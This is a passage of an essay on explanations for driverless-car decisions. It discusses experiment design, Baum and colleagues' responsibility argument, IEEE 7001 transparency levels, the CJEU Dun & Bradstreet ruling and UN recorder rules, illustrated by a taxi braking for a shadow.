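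A simulator can give participants a sense of being inside the car. It also lets researchers record behaviour, such as steering or pressing a button, and introduce faults that would be too dangerous on a road. However, the simulator in Omeiza and colleagues' experiment didn't move, so passengers never felt the car brake, and a jolt may be what makes a real passenger want an explanation.

On a real road, passengers feel the car move and face some actual risk, so their reactions are more believable. But traffic varies between rides, which makes it harder to tell whether one explanation worked better than another or one passenger simply had a quieter ride. When an experimenter plays the part of the automated system, as in Kim and colleagues' study, the study also doesn't test how well a real planner's decisions can be explained. And researchers can't safely make a car misjudge the road to see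 how passengers respond. Kaufman and colleagues kept their study off real roads to protect participants.

A better experiment would use a working planner in a simulator and four groups of passengers. The first group would hear faithful explanations, the second plausible but false ones, the third vague ones, and the fourth none. Afterwards, all the passengers would watch new scenes, predict what the car would do, and answer questions such as whether it would still have braked without the pedestrian. The researchers could check each answer by making the same change in the simulator and running the planner again.

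Researchers should also run the experiment with a second planner that drives worse. If passengers who heard faithful explanations trusted the worse planner less, while those who heard vague ones trusted both equally, this would be direct evidence that vague explanations leave trust poorly calibrated. If passengers who heard false explanations were as satisfied as those who heard faithful ones but worse at predicting what the car would do, satisfaction ratings would not show whether passengers had understood the car.

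## When a reason is owed, and to whom

An explanation can be useful to passengers even if nobody has a duty to give it. Whether somebody does depends on who is responsible for the driving and what the law requires.

### Explaining, justifying and answering

A justification shows that an action was right, whereas an explanation can be faithful even when the action was wrong. The one-second delay partly explains why Uber's car didn't brake for the woman in Tempe, but it doesn't show that the car was right to wait.

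It is harder to say whether a mistaken decision can be justified. Suppose the software in the taxi that braked for a tree's shadow had put the chance of a person in the lane at one in four. Given that figure, braking was reasonable, as it would be for a driver who saw a dim shape at dusk. A critic could still object that decent software would have put the chance much lower. The company might be able to justify braking at one in four but not using software that gets shadows so wrong.

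Answerability belongs to people and organisations. Someone is answerable for an action if others can fairly demand their reasons for it. An accident investigator can explain a crash without being answerable for it. The engineers who chose Uber's braking delay are answerable for that choice, and should be able to say what seemed good about it at the time. A list of the events in their brains might explain the choice, but it wouldn't give their reasons for it.

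It is hard to hold a car answerable for its decisions. Its software can output "I braked because I thought someone was there", and a language model can generate an apology if the passenger complains, but the apology commits nobody to anything unless the company takes responsibility for it.

### The argument from responsibility

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who act on an AI system's recommendations often need to know its reasons. In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert reads the applications for a senior job and puts April, a Black woman, among the best three, but the company's software does not. Herbert's reasons for favouring April are good but not conclusive, and a trustworthy watchdog has accredited the software as reliable. The software may have left her out because people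 with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs, or because it is biased against Black women. Herbert can't tell which, so he doesn't know whether following its recommendation would be good judgement or discrimination.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a decision based on an AI system does someone a serious wrong, there should be a person who can properly take the blame.
2. If the system decides alone, there often isn't one, so a human should often make the final decision.
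3. People are directly responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, including whether it wrongs someone.
4. When the human and the system disagree, and the human's own reasons aren't conclusive, the human can't know this without an explanation of the recommendation.
5. Explanations that give the system's reasons are especially good for settling such disagreements.

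So a system that advises people on serious decisions should often supply its reasons.

Baum and colleagues give two reasons for the first premise. People who may face blame have an incentive to take more care. Also, if software discriminates against April, it seems unjust for her to have nobody to be angry with, as if she were the victim of a natural disaster.

The argument applies to some of the work people do for driverless cars. Suppose a taxi stops at roadworks and recommends waiting, and a remote worker has to decide whether to send it through. She sees an open lane on the camera feed. The taxi's lidar may have detected someone behind a digger, hidden from the camera, or the taxi may be treating a fallen cone as a sign that the lane is closed. She should wait if there is a person and probably go if there is only a fallen cone, but she can't tell which it is from "Recommendation: wait".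 Baum and colleagues would call the first case a disagreement of fact and the second a disagreement of relation, because she and the taxi agree about the cone but not about whether it counts against going.

Their argument doesn't require the taxi to have reasons in any demanding sense. For them, a reason is any information that plays the right role in producing a recommendation, whether or not the system is aware of it. A sceptic who thinks that machines have only causes could accept the argument and use a word other than "reason".

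They require an explanation to cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation, but they would let engineers take the reasons from a simpler model if it gives much the same recommendations as the original for similar inputs. This is risky because two models can agree on all the similar inputs and still rely on different information. For example, if every person in the test scenes cast a shadow, a simple model that responded to people would match a network that responded to shadows.

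### Letting the company answer

Baum and colleagues doubt that a company could avoid the argument by answering for the car's decisions itself, because blame is hard to place when many people have contributed to a decision. If a driverless car kills a pedestrian, the fault might lie with the carmaker, the firm that supplied the lidar or the company that owns the car. Perhaps none of them could have foreseen the error, or they all did as well as anyone could. If a human could have overruled the car, that person is at least easy to identify.

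But being easy to find doesn't make someone responsible. Baum and colleagues consider Uber's safety driver the most obvious candidate for blame in Tempe, though not the only one. She was answerable for not watching the road, but she didn't choose the one-second delay, and the car warned her too late for her to overrule it.

They also acknowledge that autonomous vehicles may be an exception. If the cars drive clearly better than people, and emergencies leave no time to hand over control with an explanation, it may be best to let the cars decide and accept that sometimes nobody will be to blame.

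This makes the company's offer more attractive, because answering is less demanding than taking moral blame. A company can investigate a stop, report what caused it and defend the rule behind it, even if no individual did anything wrong. Baum and colleagues leave open whether the law should hold companies to account in this way. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes in that direction by providing for an "authorised self-driving entity", such as a car's manufacturer, to take responsibility for how the car drives itself.

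The company can give a true answer about a particular stop only if it can find out what the stop depended on. If the car kept no usable record, a spokesperson can explain the stop no better than a chatbot with no driving data. So even if the company answers, somebody still needs an explanation from the system.

### What a passenger can demand

Passengers aren't responsible for the driving, so under this argument they have no claim to reasons. Unlike Herbert, who needs the software's reasons because he has to decide about April, the taxi passenger has nothing to decide about the braking.

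This objection is right about the argument, but people can have other grounds for demanding a reason. April decides nothing either, and Baum and colleagues think she deserves an explanation because of what the decision did to her. A passenger who breaks a wrist when a taxi brakes for a shadow has a similar claim. So does a cyclist who is knocked down by the taxi and never agreed to ride in it. The claim gets weaker as the harm gets smaller. Nobody owes a passenger a reason for every touch of the brakes, though a company may be wise to offer one after a hard stop.

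Passengers make a few decisions, such as whether to get out of a taxi that has stopped in a strange place. To decide, they mostly need to know whether the car is about to move and what is coming up behind it. A good state display can show both without explaining why the car stopped.

### Data and reasons in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, the transparency standard that Winfield and colleagues described in draft, was published in March 2022. It sets levels of transparency for each group of people who might need information. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) list the levels for users in *Mind The Gap*. They worked from a late draft, which they found didn't differ significantly from the final version for their purposes. The taxi examples here are invented.

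| Level | What users get | In a driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing | No information about how the car behaves |
| 1 | General principles and example scenarios | A web page explaining that the car brakes for people in its lane |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulated ride in the app |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system just did | "The car braked because it detected what looked like a person in the lane." |
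| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of what it does in a given situation | "If someone stepped off that kerb, the car would stop." |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | More detail in heavy traffic, or for a rider who can't see the road |

The first two levels are documentation, from which passengers can learn how the car generally behaves but not why it braked at a particular moment. Winfield and colleagues describe level 3 as a "why did you just do that?" function and level 4 as a "what would you do if … ?" function. Level 4 should help passengers most in predicting what the car will do. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues thought that levels 3 and 4 were both beyond the state of the art in robotics.

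Designers can provide a higher level without the ones below it, so a taxi company could provide the simulated ride without the web page. Under the draft, a system complied with the standard if it reached level 1 for just one group, although Winfield and colleagues warn that calling such a system "compliant" without giving its levels would be misleading. They imagine a hospital cleaning robot whose makers leave out both question-answering functions because it does so few things that lights and sounds are enough, but that argument would be hard to make for a taxi.

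Since the standard requires information to be truthful, an invented reason shouldn't count. But Winfield and colleagues describe the test for each level as whether the required property is present. A language model with no driving data could produce a fluent answer every time somebody pressed the "why" button, so an assessor would also have to test whether the answers were faithful.

Schor and colleagues surveyed and interviewed designers about the standard. The designers considered transparency important and difficult, and welcomed help with it, but many didn't find the standard's recommendations particularly appropriate.

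The draft's levels for accident investigators separate data from reasons more clearly. Level 1 requires a device that records the robot's surroundings, and level 2 requires a log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs. Level 3 adds high-level decisions to the log, level 4 adds the reasons for them, and level 5 adds tools for viewing the log. In the taxi, a level 3 log might contain "brake hard", and a level 4 log "brake hard: pedestrian in lane".

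Winfield and colleagues report some disagreement among the standard's drafters about whether such interpretation is desirable, because the system that produces it may introduce errors. That risk is a good argument for storing the sensor data alongside the reasons, so that investigators can check one against the other, but a weaker argument for leaving the reasons out. A planner's record of which object made it brake is evidence that investigators may not be able to recover from the camera images.

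### The credit-scoring case

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on whether handing over an algorithm counts as an explanation, though the case concerned a phone contract. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a mobile operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told CK that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and argued that a trade secret protected the rest. According to the referring Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

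The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian court's expert thought this should include the mathematical formula behind her score. The Court of Justice held that neither the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A taxi company that tried to explain why its car braked by handing over the car's whole program would fail the same test.

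The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used and how. A merely plausible account wouldn't be enough. The Court reasoned that people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest such decisions if they don't understand the reasons for them. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see.

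The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much different data about her would have changed the result. Baum and colleagues are less satisfied with this kind of explanation. Suppose CK learns that she would have got the contract if she hadn't moved house recently. She still doesn't know whether the software counted the move against her or stopped counting her years at the old address in her favour. In the hiring case, Herbert might accept one of these reasons and not the other. CK needs the distinction less if the company has the wrong date for her move, but she would need it to argue that the rule is unfair.

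The ruling applies to decisions that software alone makes about people, using their personal data, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Braking for a shadow isn't a decision about a taxi's passenger, so the passenger probably couldn't use the ruling to demand a reason. A rider might have a better chance if the company's software had closed their account for suspected fraud. The EU's AI Act doesn't give the passenger a right to a reason either. As adopted in 2024, it leaves road vehicles almost entirely to separate vehicle-safety laws, and its right to an explanation covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

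### Recorders and safety cases

Vehicle rules focus more on records. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Vehicles must have a system that records safety-relevant data and keeps it "available for oversight". UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the European Commission (2025) describes a slower procedure for new UN regulations, in which countries have six months to block them.

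According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of documents from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the forum, the draft rules relied less on pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, monitoring of cars in use, and a "safety case", which is a company's argument, backed by evidence, that its cars are safe enough. The European Union similarly requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. These documents justify putting the cars on the road, but a car with an excellent safety case can still make a bad decision, such as braking for a shadow.

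The recorders mostly store internal state and pictures of the road. According to UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), the group working on them agreed on a definition of "detected objects" in February. A proposed amendment published by UNECE would require camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. For the taxi, such a record might show an empty lane, an object labelled "pedestrian" and hard braking. An investigator could make a good guess at the cause from that, but couldn't rule out others, such as a radar fault.

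The recorders give people in the car very little information. Under UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a car with manual controls must be able to display when someone switched the automation on or off. This could help a driver show that the car was driving itself at the time of a crash. The requirement doesn't cover a taxi without manual controls, and the display wouldn't show why the car braked.

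### One stop, three answers

Suppose the passenger broke a wrist when the taxi braked for the tree's shadow. The passenger, an engineer and a court all want to know what happened.

When the car brakes suddenly, the passenger needs an answer within seconds. By then, the car may have detected only that the "pedestrian" has vanished. It can truthfully tell the passenger, "The car braked because it detected what looked like a person in the lane. It no longer detects anyone. Press Help if you are hurt." This rules out a brake failure without claiming that there was a person. Once engineers have examined the recording, the company can add that the car mistook a tree's shadow for a person and could do so again on that road in similar light until they change the software.

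The engineer needs to reproduce the mistake. The answer should give the car's speed, its distance from the shadow, how hard it braked and how long the "pedestrian" label lasted (about 2.7 seconds). It should also report that, in tests, the car drives on when the engineer deletes the label, and the label never appears when the engineer edits out the shadow. It must also include the software version and the original sensor data, so that the engineer can repeat these tests and look for other shadows that cause the same mistake.

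Suppose the passenger sues, and the case depends on whether the company took reasonable care. The court needs the engineer's findings in plain language, evidence that nobody has altered the recording, and medical evidence that the braking caused the injury. Someone from the company also needs to answer for the choices behind the stop, such as how hard the car brakes for that label and how the company tested it in low sun. If this was the first such mistake in millions of miles, the company may be able to justify operating the car. If the company had already received forty reports of its taxis braking for shadows and changed nothing, a faithful explanation of this stop would help the passenger's case.
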